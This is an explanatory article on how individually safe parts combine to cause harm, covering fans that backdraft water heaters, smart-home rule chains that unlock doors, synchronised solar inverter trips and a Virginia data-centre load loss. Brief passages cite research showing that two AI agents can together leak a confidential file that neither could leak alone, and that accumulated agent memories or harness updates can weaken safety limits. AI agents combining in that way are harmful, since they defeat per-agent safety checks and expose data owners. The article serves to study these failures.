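# How individually safe devices and agents combine to cause collective harm

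## Why the safety of each device does not guarantee the safety of the whole

Collective harm is harm that several devices cause together and that none of them would have caused alone. It occurs in homes, power grids, cars and data centres, and in software where several AI programs work on one task. Often every part is safe on its own. A manufacturer tests a thermostat, an inspector approves a boiler, a company evaluates an AI model, and all of them are right about what they checked. The harm arises when somebody connects the parts, or merely installs them in the same building.

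Safety engineers, control theorists and computer scientists study this problem using different terms, so some definitions are needed first. A device is a machine or program that senses its surroundings and acts on them according to its own rule. Examples include a bathroom fan that starts when the air is damp and a script that adds servers when a website gets busy. An agent is a device or program that chooses its actions to pursue a goal, and an AI agent is one that runs on an AI model.

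The state of a group of devices is everything about them and their surroundings that affects what happens next. In a house, this includes which fans are on, how warm the chimney is and whether a window is open. People decide beforehand which states are harmful, usually by setting a limit on a quantity such as temperature, pressure or speed.

A device is individually safe if it causes no harmful state when it runs and the others are at rest. Whether a device meets this definition depends on where it is used. Nancy Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2012), a standard work on accidents in complex systems, gives the example of a valve in a chemical plant. An engineer can establish on a test bench how reliably the valve opens and closes, but calling it safe is meaningless without specifying the plant.

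Emergent behaviour is behaviour of the whole that appears only when the parts interact. Leveson counts safety as an emergent property, as does *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper that applies the lessons of engineering disasters to AI. The paper adds that an emergent property has a short description at the level of the whole and an unwieldy one at the level of the parts. For example, the air pressure in a house is a single number, but describing it through the parts would mean listing every fan and every crack in the walls.

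Cumulative harm results from a series of individually harmless changes. A single device can cause it over time, so cumulative harm is not always collective, though it can be. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026), which concerns AI agents whose supporting software (the "harness") changes as they work, describes earlier research on agents that store their past experiences. Each stored experience was benign, but as they accumulated, they jointly weakened the agent's safety limits when it drew on several at once.

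### Harm without a broken part or an attacker

Leveson distinguishes accidents caused by failures, in which a component does not perform its intended function, from what she calls component interaction accidents, in which every part meets its requirements. Her example is the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft. When its legs unfolded during the descent, they produced brief spurious signals, which was normal. The onboard software treated the signals as touchdown, as its specification required, and shut off the descent engines, so the craft fell to the surface.

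Leveson puts the fault in the design of the whole system, though one could fairly call the software's wrong specification a fault in a part. Widening "intended function" to cover every interaction would mean that every accident involves a failure. But this wider definition gives little help to the people who test the software, because they can find the mistake only by looking at the legs as well. Leveson's practical conclusion, that more reliable legs and software would not have kept the lander from crashing, holds under either definition. Conversely, a system with unreliable parts can be safe if its designers make every breakdown end in a harmless state.

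Collective harm also differs from sabotage because it can happen without anyone intending it, breaking into a device or feeding one false readings. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026), a mathematical paper on AI agents, states explicitly that the effect it proves does not depend on adversarial design. An attacker can still exploit a harmful combination that already exists, for instance by switching on several devices that seldom run together.

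The harm may look the same whatever caused it. For example, combustion gases from a boiler or water heater can enter a building, which building engineers call spillage. The definition from ASTM, the standards organisation, lists three causes: backdrafting, a blocked vent, and leaks in the venting system. A blocked or leaking vent is a broken part, but backdrafting, in which the gas in the vent flows the wrong way, can happen while every appliance in the house works as its maker intended.

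### Four fans and a water heater

Many gas water heaters have a natural-draught flue, a vertical pipe with no fan. The hot exhaust gas is lighter than the air around it, so it rises and leaves the house. The pull is weak, only a few pascals (Pa), compared with about 100,000 Pa for ordinary air pressure.

Extractor fans work against this pull. They push air out of the house, which lowers the pressure indoors slightly below the pressure outdoors and draws replacement air in through gaps in the walls, windows and doors. If the indoor pressure falls too far, the flow in the flue reverses and exhaust gas, which can contain carbon monoxide, comes into the room.

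How far the pressure can safely drop depends on the appliance. *Depressurization Analysis*, a calculator from the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), lists limits of 5 Pa for a water heater that stands alone on a chimney of the correct size and 2 Pa for an "orphaned" one on a chimney of the wrong size. An orphaned heater is typically what remains after someone removes a furnace that shared the chimney. Singer and Rapp (2014), in a presentation on combustion safety, give limits of 2, 3 and 5 Pa for different natural-draught arrangements. The figure of 5 Pa below is therefore an illustration, not a universal threshold.

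The remaining ingredient is the relation between pressure and leakage. AIVC's *What is the relationship between pressure and leakage air flow rate?* gives it as

Q = C·ΔP^n

where Q is the flow of air through the leaks, ΔP the pressure difference, and C a number that is large for a leaky house and small for a tight one. The exponent n lies between 0.5, for fully turbulent flow, and 1, for smooth flow. In real buildings it is usually near 0.65, and the law holds well below 100 Pa.

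Suppose N identical fans each remove a flow q, which does not change with the small pressures involved. Once the pressure settles, air enters as fast as it leaves, so N·q = C·ΔP^0.65 and therefore ΔP = (N·q/C)^(1/0.65). If one fan alone produces a drop of 1 Pa, then q/C equals 1 and ΔP = N^1.54.

| Fans running | Separate effects added together | Actual pressure drop | Drop after switching one fan off |
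|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 Pa | 1.0 Pa | 0 Pa |
| 2 | 2 Pa | 2.9 Pa | 1.0 Pa |
| 3 | 3 Pa | 5.4 Pa | 2.9 Pa |
| 4 | 4 Pa | 8.4 Pa | 5.4 Pa |

Three fans running together exceed the limit of 5 Pa, although their separate effects add up to only 3 Pa. Because the exponent is below 1, each further pascal draws in less additional air than the one before, so replacing the air that the third fan removes requires a disproportionately large drop in pressure. If the exponent were exactly 1, adding the separate effects would give the right answer.

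Three fans fail only narrowly. PNNL's calculator uses a default exponent of 0.67, which gives 5.2 Pa, still too much, but three fans would pass with an exponent above about 0.68. Four fans fail by a wide margin either way. Two fans are too many for an orphaned water heater, which has a limit of 2 Pa.

The combined pressure drop also exceeds the sum of the separate drops when appliances differ in strength, as real ones do. PNNL gives the example of a house with a bathroom fan of 80 cubic feet per minute (cfm), a kitchen fan of 120 cfm and a clothes dryer of 200 cfm, sealed so that running all three together produces a drop of 2 Pa. Putting the appliances into the same formula one at a time gives drops of roughly 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7 Pa. These add up to 1.2 Pa, a little over half the drop when all three run together.

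A house's airtightness matters as much as its fans. JLC's *IECC/IRC Code Conflict Regarding House Depressurization*, a building trade article, describes a much tighter house than PNNL's, where 200 cfm of exhaust lowers the pressure by 5 Pa and 300 cfm by 10 Pa. One strong kitchen fan can cause the 10 Pa drop, so it is unsafe in that house even on its own, and an ordinary check of the fan would find the problem. In PNNL's house, the same fan would lower the pressure by only about 1.3 Pa.

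*Depressurization, backdrafting, and spillage from vented gas appliances*, which reviewed some 50 papers and documents up to the mid-1990s, found that exhaust fans and fireplaces running together lowered indoor pressure by 3 to 8 Pa on average. Spillage seems less frequent than these figures might suggest. A later review from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, *Assessment of Literature Related to Combustion Appliance Venting Systems*, found that when researchers monitored houses, typically for a week, the conditions most likely to cause spillage were rare. It also found that existing tests do not predict spillage reliably, partly because they do not fully account for the weather. A drop of 5.4 Pa is best treated as dangerous, but whether it harms anyone depends on wind, temperature and how long the fans run.

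### Which fan did it?

An inspector who tests the fans one at a time finds a drop of 1 Pa each time and passes them all. An inspector who adds the results for three fans gets 3 Pa and passes them too. Testing the fans in pairs would not reveal the problem either, since the drop for every pair stays at 2.9 Pa. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* uses the term "higher-order failures" for cases like this, where the full combination is unsafe but every smaller one is safe. Its examples are updates to different parts of an AI agent's software, which developers accept at different times and which may never have run together before the day they cause harm.

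After an accident, people tend to ask instead whether it would have happened without a particular device. Lawyers call this the "but-for" test. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, it is by far the dominant explicit test of factual cause in Anglo-American criminal law and in torts, the law of civil wrongs.

By the but-for test, each fan is a cause of the danger when three are running, but none is when four are running, even though four are more dangerous. With three running, switching off any one lowers the pressure drop to 2.9 Pa and removes the danger. With four running, switching off any one still leaves a dangerous drop of 5.4 Pa.

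Courts do not accept the test's conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes "mixed" cases, in which there are three or more factors and any two are enough to cause the harm, so no single factor is necessary. Those responsible are still liable. The case of four fans is similar, since any three are enough to cause the harm.

The but-for question can also be asked about groups of fans. If any two of the four fans had been off, the pressure drop would have been 2.9 Pa and no harm would have followed. Nothing in the physics favours one of the six possible pairs over the others. An engineer can conclude that two fans must stop, but has to choose which two on other grounds, such as which rooms most need the ventilation.

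The definition of collective harm therefore depends on what each device would do alone. That test gives the same result for three fans as for four, so it cannot show that a group is safe. It does distinguish harm that we could have found by checking one device from harm that we could not.

### Three assumptions behind checking one device at a time

Checking devices one at a time is reasonable because it is cheap, the maker of a fan cannot know what else a household owns, and there are soon too many possible combinations for any budget to cover testing them all. Leveson, who criticizes the method, grants that studying the parts of a system separately has been highly effective in physics and structural mechanics.

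She also lists the method's assumptions. An analyst divides a system into components and its behaviour into separate events, studies each piece, and combines the results. This works if the components behave the same alone as in the whole, if there are no feedback loops or other nonlinear interactions, and if the interactions are simple enough to examine between two components at a time. For a group of devices, this means assuming that their effects simply add up, that they do not change one another's behaviour, and that order and history do not matter.

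With the fans, only the assumption that effects add up simply fails. It can also fail when protective devices act at the same moment. When one small generator disconnects from a power grid to protect itself, the loss is negligible, but if thousands disconnect at once, they can push the grid into a condition that no test of one generator would produce.

The same assumption fails for AI agents when two abilities together make possible something that neither does alone. *Safety is Non-Compositional* proves this in a deliberately small model with three capabilities and one rule: whoever has the first two obtains the third, which is forbidden. For example, if one agent can read a confidential file but not send it, and another can send email but not read the file, neither can leak the file alone, but together they can. The paper notes that a diagram whose arrows each run from one capability to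 one other cannot represent such a rule, so an analyst who relies on such diagrams will miss the danger. The theorem shows that checking each agent alone cannot guarantee safety, but it does not establish how often a leak would occur.

The fans hardly affect one another's behaviour, so the bathroom fan moves about the same amount of air whether or not the kitchen fan is on. Other devices do affect one another. A heater can warm a room until another device opens the window, protective devices can set one another off in a chain, and controllers can each try to correct what the other has just done. AI agents also affect one another, since they read one another's messages and change their plans accordingly. Testing a device with everything else at rest leaves out the signals that would make it behave differently.

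The sociologist Charles Perrow, who studied the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, called a system tightly coupled when a change in one part rapidly affects many others. He argued that accidents are inevitable in tightly coupled systems whose parts interact in ways nobody can foresee. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, find this too pessimistic. They object that Perrow considers only one engineering remedy, redundancy, and overlooks others, such as loosening the coupling. They attribute the safety of air traffic control to loose coupling, which agrees with Perrow's view that tight coupling makes a system dangerous. Its designers divided the sky into sectors, restricted the handovers between them, and kept aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct a mistake in time. Designers can thus reduce how much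 the parts of a system affect one another, though this makes the system somewhat less efficient. The same idea underlies contracts, which state what a device guarantees if its surroundings meet certain conditions.

The fans also satisfy the assumption that order and history do not matter, because the settled pressure depends only on which fans are running. A chemical reactor that Leveson describes violates this assumption, because its catalyst valve must never be open while its water valve is closed. A computer that opens both valves can therefore cause an accident by opening the catalyst valve first.

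*Runaway Reaction* (2026) defines safety for AI agents in a way that accounts for order. It treats a skill, a packaged ability that users can add to an agent, as a set of capabilities, and counts every ordered arrangement of one or more of them. If two skills have two capabilities each, with none in common, each skill has 4 arrangements. Combined, they have 64, so 56 are new, and testing either skill alone would reach none of the 56. The paper's theorem is that every skill in a safe combination must be safe, but safe skills can still form an unsafe combination. If each skill is safe, any unsafe arrangement must be among the new ones.

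If a combination is safe, each of its parts is also safe, because the paper counts using one skill alone as something the combination can do. This rule is strict for physical devices. A second fan that blows fresh air into a house can make a powerful extractor safe while both run, but the pair is still unsafe under the paper's definition because the extractor might run while the other fan is off. The strictness seems reasonable, since fans break and people switch them off.

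A device's history matters most when small effects accumulate, because each change starts from the state the previous one left. A tester who resets the device before every trial sees only the first change, even after a hundred trials.

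## Devices that trigger one another through shared equipment and shared rooms

Unlike the fans, many devices respond to one another, so one device's action triggers another's. Telephone engineers have held workshops on this problem since 1992 and call it feature interaction. A feature is one function of a telephone service, such as call forwarding, and two features interact when combining them changes how at least one behaves.

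Suppose a telephone customer subscribes to both call waiting and call forwarding. Call waiting alerts a customer who is already on the phone to a new call and lets them put the first caller on hold. Call forwarding sends any call that arrives while the line is busy to a second number. If a second call arrives while the customer is on the phone, call waiting requires the exchange to alert the customer, and call forwarding requires it to send the call to the other number. The exchange cannot do both. Neither feature contains a mistake, and either would have handled the call properly on its own. Unless the designers have decided which feature takes priority, the outcome can depend on small differences in timing, so the same customer may get different results on different days.

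The worst outcome here is a missed call, but a similar clash in a home can leave a door unlocked. Residents with no training in programming usually create these clashes. They write trigger-action rules ("if this happens, do that") on platforms such as Samsung's SmartThings or the web service IFTTT ("if this then that"). In 2020 IFTTT had 18 million registered users, who ran more than a billion rules a month.

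Many platforms also let a rule include a condition. *Cross-App Interference Threats in Smart Homes* (Chi, Zeng and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a rule that opens a window when the television comes on, if the temperature is above 30°C. The trigger is the television coming on, the condition is the temperature, and the action is opening the window. The condition only determines whether the rule acts when it is triggered, so a hot room alone does not open the window.

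### Two routes from one rule to the next

The simpler way for one rule to trigger another is through a device that both use. *A Survey on Conflict Detection in IoT-based Smart Homes* (Huang, Chaki and colleagues, 2023) describes a home with two rules. One turns on a light when the front door opens, and the other turns off a camera when the light comes on, presumably because somebody is then at home. Together they switch off the camera whenever anyone, including a burglar, opens the front door, although nobody wrote a rule to do that.

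The other route is a physical channel, a quantity such as heat or motion through which one device affects another. *SHACR* (Marghalani, Aljoby and Arslan, 2026) describes an apartment with three rules. The first runs a robot vacuum cleaner on a schedule. The second records that somebody is present whenever the motion sensor in the entrance detects movement. The third unlocks the front door when that record changes to "present" during the day. If the cleaner rolls through the hallway while the apartment is empty during the day, it triggers the sensor, the record changes to "present", and the front door unlocks. Only the first link, between the cleaner and the sensor, is physical, and the others pass through the home's software.

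The cleaner unlocks the door only when all three rules are in place, so somebody who tested them in pairs would find nothing wrong, just as with the three fans. The second rule works in a home without a dog or a robot, although it is arguably faulty on its own because motion is poor evidence of a person. A resident who buys a robot vacuum cleaner two years later has no obvious reason to reread the rule.

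In *Charting the Attack Surface of Trigger-Action IoT Platforms*, Wang, Datta and colleagues examined 315,393 rules that people had published on IFTTT by October 2018 to see which could trigger other rules. Nearly 65% could do so directly, through a shared device or online service. Only about 3% could do so through their physical surroundings, for example by heating a room, partly because many IFTTT rules deal with email, calendars and social media, which don't affect those surroundings.

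### Kinds of interference

Chi and colleagues sort the ways in which one rule can interfere with another into seven kinds.

| Kind | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Actuator race | Two rules send opposite commands to the same device | The television comes on, and one rule opens the window because it is hot while another closes it because it is raining |
| Goal conflict | Two rules work against each other through different devices | One rule turns on a heater, and another opens the window because the room is dark |
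| Covert triggering | One rule's action sets off another rule | A voice message turns on the television, which opens the window on a hot day |
| Self-disabling | One rule sets off another that undoes its work | An air conditioner pushes electricity use over a limit, so a second rule turns it off |
| Loop | Two rules keep setting each other off | Lights come on below 30 lux and go off above 50 lux |
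| Enabling condition | One rule makes another's condition true | A rule turns on the heater, and a second rule can act only while the heater is on |
| Disabling condition | One rule makes another's condition false | A night-time rule turns off a lamp that must be on for a burglar-detection rule to work |

In the first two kinds, one rule's action clashes with the other's action. In the next three, the action affects the other rule's trigger, and in the last two, it affects the other rule's condition. Interference with a condition is harder to notice because nothing goes wrong at the time. For example, the lamp goes off as the resident wanted, but the burglar-detection rule fails weeks later.

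Chi and colleagues used SmartThings to run the two window rules from the first row and see how a race ends. The window's switch sometimes received only the open command, sometimes only the close command, and sometimes both, in either order. A resident who found the window closed after one test therefore could not rely on it closing the next time it rained.

Huang and colleagues divide conflicts into five types and pay more attention to how one rule or device affects another. In the first, two rules give one device incompatible commands. In the second, they give it the same command with different settings, such as 20°C and 25°C for an air conditioner. In the third, the state of one device sets off a rule for another, as with the door, the light and the camera. In the fourth, a device sets off a rule by changing the room, as when a humidifier makes the air damp enough to start the dehumidifier.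 In the fifth, two devices push the same quantity in opposite directions, as when an air conditioner cools a room while an open window lets in hot air. This classification largely agrees with that of Chi and colleagues, who, for example, treat different settings for one device as a kind of race.

The loop in the table can occur only if the lamps add more light than the gap between the two thresholds, which is 20 lux here (lux is a measure of brightness). Suppose daylight gives the sensor 25 lux, so the first rule turns the lamps on. If they add 40 lux, the sensor reads 65 and the second rule turns them off. The reading falls back to 25 and the lamps come on again. If they add only 15 lux, the reading is 40 and they stay on. Rapid flashing can damage the lamps and cause seizures in people with photosensitive epilepsy.

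Marghalani and colleagues class a similar pair of rules as harmless. The rules turn a grow light on below 200 lux and off above 800. They reason that the two triggers can never fire together, which is true, but the triggers in a loop fire one after the other. The pair is harmless as long as the light adds less than 600 lux at the sensor, which depends on the lamp's strength and the sensor's position.

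Published automations also combine in these ways. Chi and colleagues tested 90 apps from SmartThings' public collection and found a chain of three that could unlock a door:

1. *CurlingIron* turns on a set of power outlets when a sensor detects motion.
2. *SwitchChangesMode* changes the mode of the home, such as "home" or "away", when a switch goes on or off.
3. *MakeItSo* restores a saved group of settings whenever the home enters a particular mode, and those settings can include an unlocked door.

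With the right settings, anyone who can set off the motion sensor can open the door. Another pair of apps can leave the doors unlocked when the resident uses both to lock them. *LockItWhenILeave* locks the doors when the resident goes out. *NFCTagToggle* switches appliances and locks to the opposite state when the resident taps a button. If the resident leaves and then taps the button to lock the doors, the tap unlocks them because the first app has already locked them.

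Wang and colleagues found a loop on IFTTT that runs between a phone and a calendar, without any household devices. One rule calls the user whenever a new appointment appears in the calendar, and another adds an appointment whenever the user misses a call. If the user keeps missing these calls, each one adds an appointment that triggers the next call, and the calendar fills with pointless appointments.

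### What the rules leave out

Anyone can spot some of these problems by reading two rules side by side, such as when one opens a window and the other closes it. Someone could read every rule in the house and still miss others. Marghalani and colleagues give the example of a rule that turns off a smart plug in the living room at night to save energy, and another that starts a security camera when the residents are away. If the camera draws its power from that plug, the first rule disables the second, but neither rule mentions the power connection.

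They tested how much this missing information matters by distributing 203 rules among 70 simulated apartments. The rules were adapted from public collections and the documentation of SmartThings and another platform, Home Assistant. By their count, 88 rules took part in a conflict. Of these, 38 involved contradictory commands, 31 involved a quantity such as temperature, and 19 involved a longer chain like those of the vacuum cleaner and the camera.

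They then gave the rules to Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 language model, in two tests. In one, the model had only the rules. In the other, it also had a knowledge graph, a network of entries that recorded where each device was and what it affected. One entry might record that cutting the power to the plug turns off the camera. For comparison, they rebuilt IoTC², an earlier program that looks for contradictory commands.

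| Method | Conflicted rules found, out of 88 | False alarms among 115 harmless rules |
|---|---|---|
| IoTC², rules only | 38 | 14 |
| Language model, rules only | 42 | 14 |
| Language model, rules and graph | 70 | 20 |
| Language model, rules and seven worked examples | 53 | 19 |
| Language model, rules, graph and seven worked examples | 79 | 0 |

IoTC² found essentially all the contradictory commands but none of the other 50 conflicting rules. Without the graph, the language model did little better. A newer model might guess more of the missing connections, but no model can determine from the rules alone which plug a camera uses.

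The perfect score for false alarms deserves less weight because Marghalani and colleagues chose four of the seven examples to match mistakes the system had made on these same rules. They expect it to do worse in real homes. They also knew everything about their simulated building, whereas a household would have to discover and record its own wiring. Without examples, the model found only about half of the conflicts that ran through a quantity such as temperature, even with the graph. Other tools that search for harmful interactions between automations, such as Soteria, IotSan and IoTSeer, also need some description of how the devices work.

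### How common risky combinations are

*How Risky Are Real Users' IFTTT Applets?* (Cobb, Surbatovich and colleagues, 2020) examined rules that people had installed. In the spring of 2018, the researchers collected 732 applets, as IFTTT calls its rules, from 28 users recruited on online forums, most of which were about home automation. An automated check flagged 57% of the rules because they could reveal private information or give an outsider control. For example, a rule that posts to Facebook when somebody moves at the front door could reveal private information, and a rule that unlocks the house when an email contains a certain word could give an outsider control.

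Most of the apparent danger disappeared when the researchers considered what each rule was for and who could see or influence it. Many rules that appeared to send information to other people only emailed the user, and many that outsiders could trigger only added a line to a log. Just over 3% of all the rules could plausibly reveal something harmful, and 8.6% presented a serious risk of outside control.

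These figures describe rules one at a time, so they do not show how often rules combine badly. Even the person affected may have trouble finding out. For example, an applet created a Facebook post that one participant did not want, and he was unsure which of his applets had done it.

Users' full sets of rules are private, so Wang and colleagues assembled plausible sets from published rules. When they favoured rules with many installations, 66% of the sets had at least one problem between rules. The most common problem was duplication, in which an action happens twice. That would be serious for a device that injects medicine but rarely matters for a light. They also considered what would happen if everyone who had published rules was using all of their own rules at once. About one in five people who had published at least ten rules would then have a problem other than duplication.

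Both figures could be too high or too low. Wang and colleagues assumed that any action that might trigger another rule would do so, which inflates the count. But IFTTT does not publish the conditions in its rules, so they could not count cases where an action interferes with a rule's conditions.

Trimananda, Aqajari and colleagues studied 198 official and 69 third-party SmartThings apps in 2020. They found conflicts in close to 60% of the pairs that used the same device, more than 90% of the pairs that interacted physically, and around 11% of the pairs that shared a stored value. These percentages are high partly because they exclude pairs with nothing in common, such as two apps that control unrelated devices in different rooms.

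*SAFECHAIN* (2019) reports a survey in which people rated their willingness to use 34 rules, half of them ordinary and half from a collection that the researchers had designed to contain harmful chains. People preferred the ordinary rules, but a large share were also willing to use rules that could form a chain. A complete chain was more likely when several people shared a home, since each could contribute a rule without knowing about the others. Survey answers are weaker evidence than installed rules, but they make it believable that people would install rules that form a harmful chain.

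The most recent figures come from Marghalani and colleagues, who simulated 70 apartments. In these, 43% of the rules were involved in a conflict, and 39 apartments had at least one conflict. They describe this distribution as representative of real deployments, which is doubtful because their apartments have about three rules each, whereas the users Cobb and colleagues studied had 26 applets on average. Three rules form 3 pairs and 26 form 325, so an active user has far more opportunities for a conflict, even if each pair is less likely to cause one.

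Studies that consider only automation rules may miss some of the danger in a home. In 2023 Chi, Zeng and Du pointed out that earlier research had considered only automation apps, although people also control devices by voice, by phone and by hand. Many homes also use several platforms, each of which tracks the state of only some of the devices. *From Ideal to Real* (2026) reports an experiment with a digital twin, a software copy of a home, in which a language model imitated the residents' behaviour. The simulated home became more vulnerable to harmful interactions between rules once the residents began to act.

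### Harmless and intended combinations

Many combinations that a checker flags are harmless, and some are what the resident wants. Chaining is one of the attractions of trigger-action rules. For example, a resident may want the lights to dim when the television comes on. Chi and colleagues acknowledge that some of the interferences they detect are desirable, and they leave the decision to the resident because they doubt that any program could tell which ones are.

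Marghalani and colleagues traced IoTC²'s 14 false alarms to three patterns. One is a pair of rules that do opposite things in different circumstances, such as irrigation that starts when the soil is dry and stops when it rains. Another is a pair with separate thresholds, as with the grow light. The third is an emergency rule that deliberately overrides an everyday one, such as a rule that unlocks a door when there is smoke, even though another rule keeps it locked while the residents are out. Removing that conflict could trap somebody in a fire.

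This is a good reason to distrust the high percentages, such as 66%, because they measure how often rules can affect one another, which is much more often than they do harm. It is a weaker reason to dismiss the problem, because the same combination can be harmless on one day and dangerous on another. A resident who turns on the television from the sofa may be glad that the window opens, but if they turn it on by voice message on the way home, the window opens in an empty house.

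The study by Cobb and colleagues is the sceptics' best evidence, since it shows that few flagged rules are dangerous in practice. But about two thirds of the rules it counts as a serious risk of outside control start another automation outside IFTTT. The researchers could not see what those automations did, so they could not judge the rules on their own.

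## Protective devices that act at the same moment or in a chain

Devices meant only to prevent damage can clash, as home automations do, because nobody considers them together. Power plants, rooftop solar systems and data centres have equipment that protects them by disconnecting them from the grid when the supply becomes abnormal. But thousands of simultaneous disconnections can destabilise the grid, and in some conditions each disconnection causes the next.

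A grid's wires store almost no energy, so power plants must at every moment produce as much power as customers use. If they produce too much, the generators speed up and the frequency of the alternating current rises, and if they produce too little, it falls. The frequency should be 50 hertz (Hz, cycles per second) in Europe and 60 Hz in North America, and it is practically the same across a whole connected grid.

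Voltage differs from place to place on a grid, and operators must keep it within limits because high voltage damages equipment and low voltage stops equipment from working. Voltage depends largely on reactive power, which flows back and forth between the grid and the equipment on it without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage nearby, and equipment that supplies it raises the voltage. Lines that carry little power also supply reactive power, so the voltage tends to rise when demand drops.

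### Solar inverters with the same threshold

A solar inverter converts the direct current from the panels into alternating current for the grid. German rules used to require every generator on the low-voltage network, where most rooftop systems connect, to switch off as soon as the frequency reached 50.2 Hz. A frequency that high means the grid has too much power, so each inverter that switches off helps a little. *The German 50.2 Hz problem*, by the energy-equipment testing company DNV, calls the rule appropriate in itself, but says nobody could have found its flaw by testing a single inverter, because the flaw was that all the inverters would switch off together.

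*Study on the 50.2Hz Problem* (2011), a joint project of network operators and the solar industry, counted about 315,000 systems that needed new settings, with a combined capacity of about 9 gigawatts. Rooftop systems of up to 10 kilowatts could keep the old setting.

The European grid has reserves for a much smaller loss. Operators plan for a sudden imbalance of at most 3 GW across the whole of continental Europe, according to *Dispersed Generation Impact on CE Region Security* (2014) by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators. That is the loss if two large nuclear units on the same connection fail together. Solar systems seldom run at full capacity, but in ENTSO-E's worst case, a sunny day, the generators with this threshold produce about three quarters of their capacity. At that rate, 9 GW of capacity would supply just under 7 GW, more than twice the loss that operators plan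 for.

ENTSO-E also simulated the danger that would remain after Germany and Italy made their planned changes to the settings. The simulation starts with low demand and a frequency of 50.1 Hz, slightly too high. Then 2,000 MW of demand disappears, as it would if a cable exporting power to Britain failed. The frequency passes 50.2 Hz and 6,253 MW of generation switches off, about three times the demand that disappeared, so the surplus becomes a shortage and the frequency falls. Other small generators totaling 717 MW switch off at 49.8, 49.7 and 49.6 Hz, and more than 5,000 MW switches off at 49.5 Hz. The simulated grid survives because automatic equipment starts cutting off customers at 49 Hz. Before the changes, the first stage of these cuts would not have prevented a collapse on a sunny, windy day.

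The risk of this sequence depends on the grid's starting frequency. ENTSO-E finds practically no risk of reaching 50.2 Hz if the frequency is exactly 50 Hz when 2,000 MW of demand disappears, but a real risk if it is 50.1 Hz, even with ordinary demand. The grid had settled at about 50.1 Hz around midday on 4 May 2012, during normal operation.

Engineers can remove the danger by giving the inverters different thresholds, so that they switch off in stages, or by having each inverter reduce its output gradually as the frequency rises. Suppose 9 GW of solar power has thresholds spread evenly from 50.2 to 51.2 Hz, and the grid has 2 GW too much power and no other reserves. Each rise of 0.1 Hz switches off 0.9 GW. The surplus is gone at about 50.42 Hz, so the frequency stops rising and the other 7 GW keeps running. With a single threshold, all 9 GW would switch off before any inverter could measure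 the effect of the others.

The inverters do not need to communicate for this to work, because each one measures the frequency, which already reflects what the others have done. The 2011 study proposed gradual reduction for about a third of the retrofit and spread-out thresholds for the rest. Technicians would have to visit most of the sites, covering 8,500 to 11,000 systems a month for about three years. The expected cost was €65 million to €175 million, or roughly €200 to €550 per system.

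ENTSO-E calculated that up to 4,500 MW of generation could safely keep the old threshold of 50.2 Hz. If that much switches off at once, the simulated frequency steadies just above 49.7 Hz and automatic equipment does not cut off any customers.

If all the inverters then reconnect at the same moment, the frequency rises above 50.2 Hz again and they all switch off, which DNV calls the "yo-yo effect". A pair of lighting rules can make lamps flash for the same reason. ENTSO-E recommended that small plants wait until the frequency has been stable for one to five minutes, then increase their output by at most a fifth of their maximum output per minute.

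Germany made the new settings compulsory by ordinance in 2012. According to Clean Energy Wire's *Solar power poses no risk to German grid stability*, solar inverters throughout Europe have had to behave this way since 2018, and gradual reduction has already helped steady the frequency on some occasions.

### Data centres in Virginia

Customers, like generators, can unbalance a grid. Equipment in data centres switches to batteries and backup generators when the grid voltage drops or rises too far. On 22 July 2026, many data centres in northern Virginia made this switch within about a minute and a half.

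*July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) presents the preliminary findings of PJM, which runs the largest electric grid in the United States, and Dominion, the local utility. At 07:56 a conductor on a 230-kilovolt line pulled out of its fitting, apparently because badly tightened bolts had let it overheat, and caused a short circuit. Protective equipment disconnected the line within about a twentieth of a second. The equipment then reconnected the line several times, as utilities normally arrange in case a fault is temporary. This fault was permanent, so each attempt caused another short circuit and disconnection.

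Dominion recorded a loss of 2,970 MW of demand at 07:56:33 and another of 1,099 MW at 07:57:40. The frequency reached 60.092 Hz. PJM reduced generation and brought the imbalance back within its limits in nine minutes, and the data centres returned to the grid within half an hour. PJM reported no significant effect on reliability, so the event was a near miss.

The two waves add up to 4,069 MW, but PJM reports a net loss of about 3,800 MW. Demand across PJM's territory fell by 3,779 MW, and Dominion measured a drop of 3,869 MW. In November, PJM (2026) put the figure at nearly 3.9 GW. These differences are small relative to the event, but they make any calculation from the separate waves approximate.

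A review by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the continent's grid standards, would be the natural way to check these findings. *Large Load Risk* (Henry, 2026) mentions two NERC reviews of similar losses, but both cover earlier events, one in Virginia and one in Texas.

Frequency is the same everywhere on a grid, so identical frequency thresholds can make devices hundreds of kilometres apart act at the same moment. A voltage dip is local, so it can affect thousands of devices at once only if they are close together. Northern Virginia has two clusters of data centres whose demand can reach about 4,250 MW and 2,190 MW, and their equipment is very similar. In POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, Shalin Savalia, who designs power systems for data centres at Amazon Web Services, writes that companies copied the same designs from one campus to the next,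 and argues that no individual setting was wrong.

The cause of the second wave is less clear. PJM says the first wave raised the voltage, and the high voltage made more data centres disconnect. But the damaged line had just reconnected twice more, and the second wave came ten seconds after the last attempt. Some data centres count voltage dips and disconnect after the third within a minute, and NERC attributes most of a smaller loss in July 2024 to this. If high voltage caused the second wave, the data centres were responding to one another and a larger first wave would have produced a larger second one, whereas repeated dips would mean they were all responding to the same line.

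### How far a chain can run

When one device's reaction causes the next device to react, the result is a cascade. A simple formula describes how far it runs. Suppose that the first loss is L megawatts and that each lost megawatt causes R more. The first loss then causes a second one of R·L, which causes a third of R²·L, and so on:

total loss = L + R·L + R²·L + … = L / (1 − R)

This holds as long as R is below 1. If R is 0.5, the total is twice the first loss, and if R is 0.9, it is ten times the first loss. Once R reaches 1, each loss is at least as large as the one before and the sum has no limit. The chain then stops only when nothing is left to disconnect or something outside it intervenes. (R is a simple case of loop gain, a measure that engineers use for controllers.)

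In Virginia the second wave was 0.37 times the size of the first. If PJM's explanation is right and R stayed at 0.37, a third wave of about 407 MW should have followed, and the total should have approached 4,710 MW. Dominion's timeline contains no third wave.

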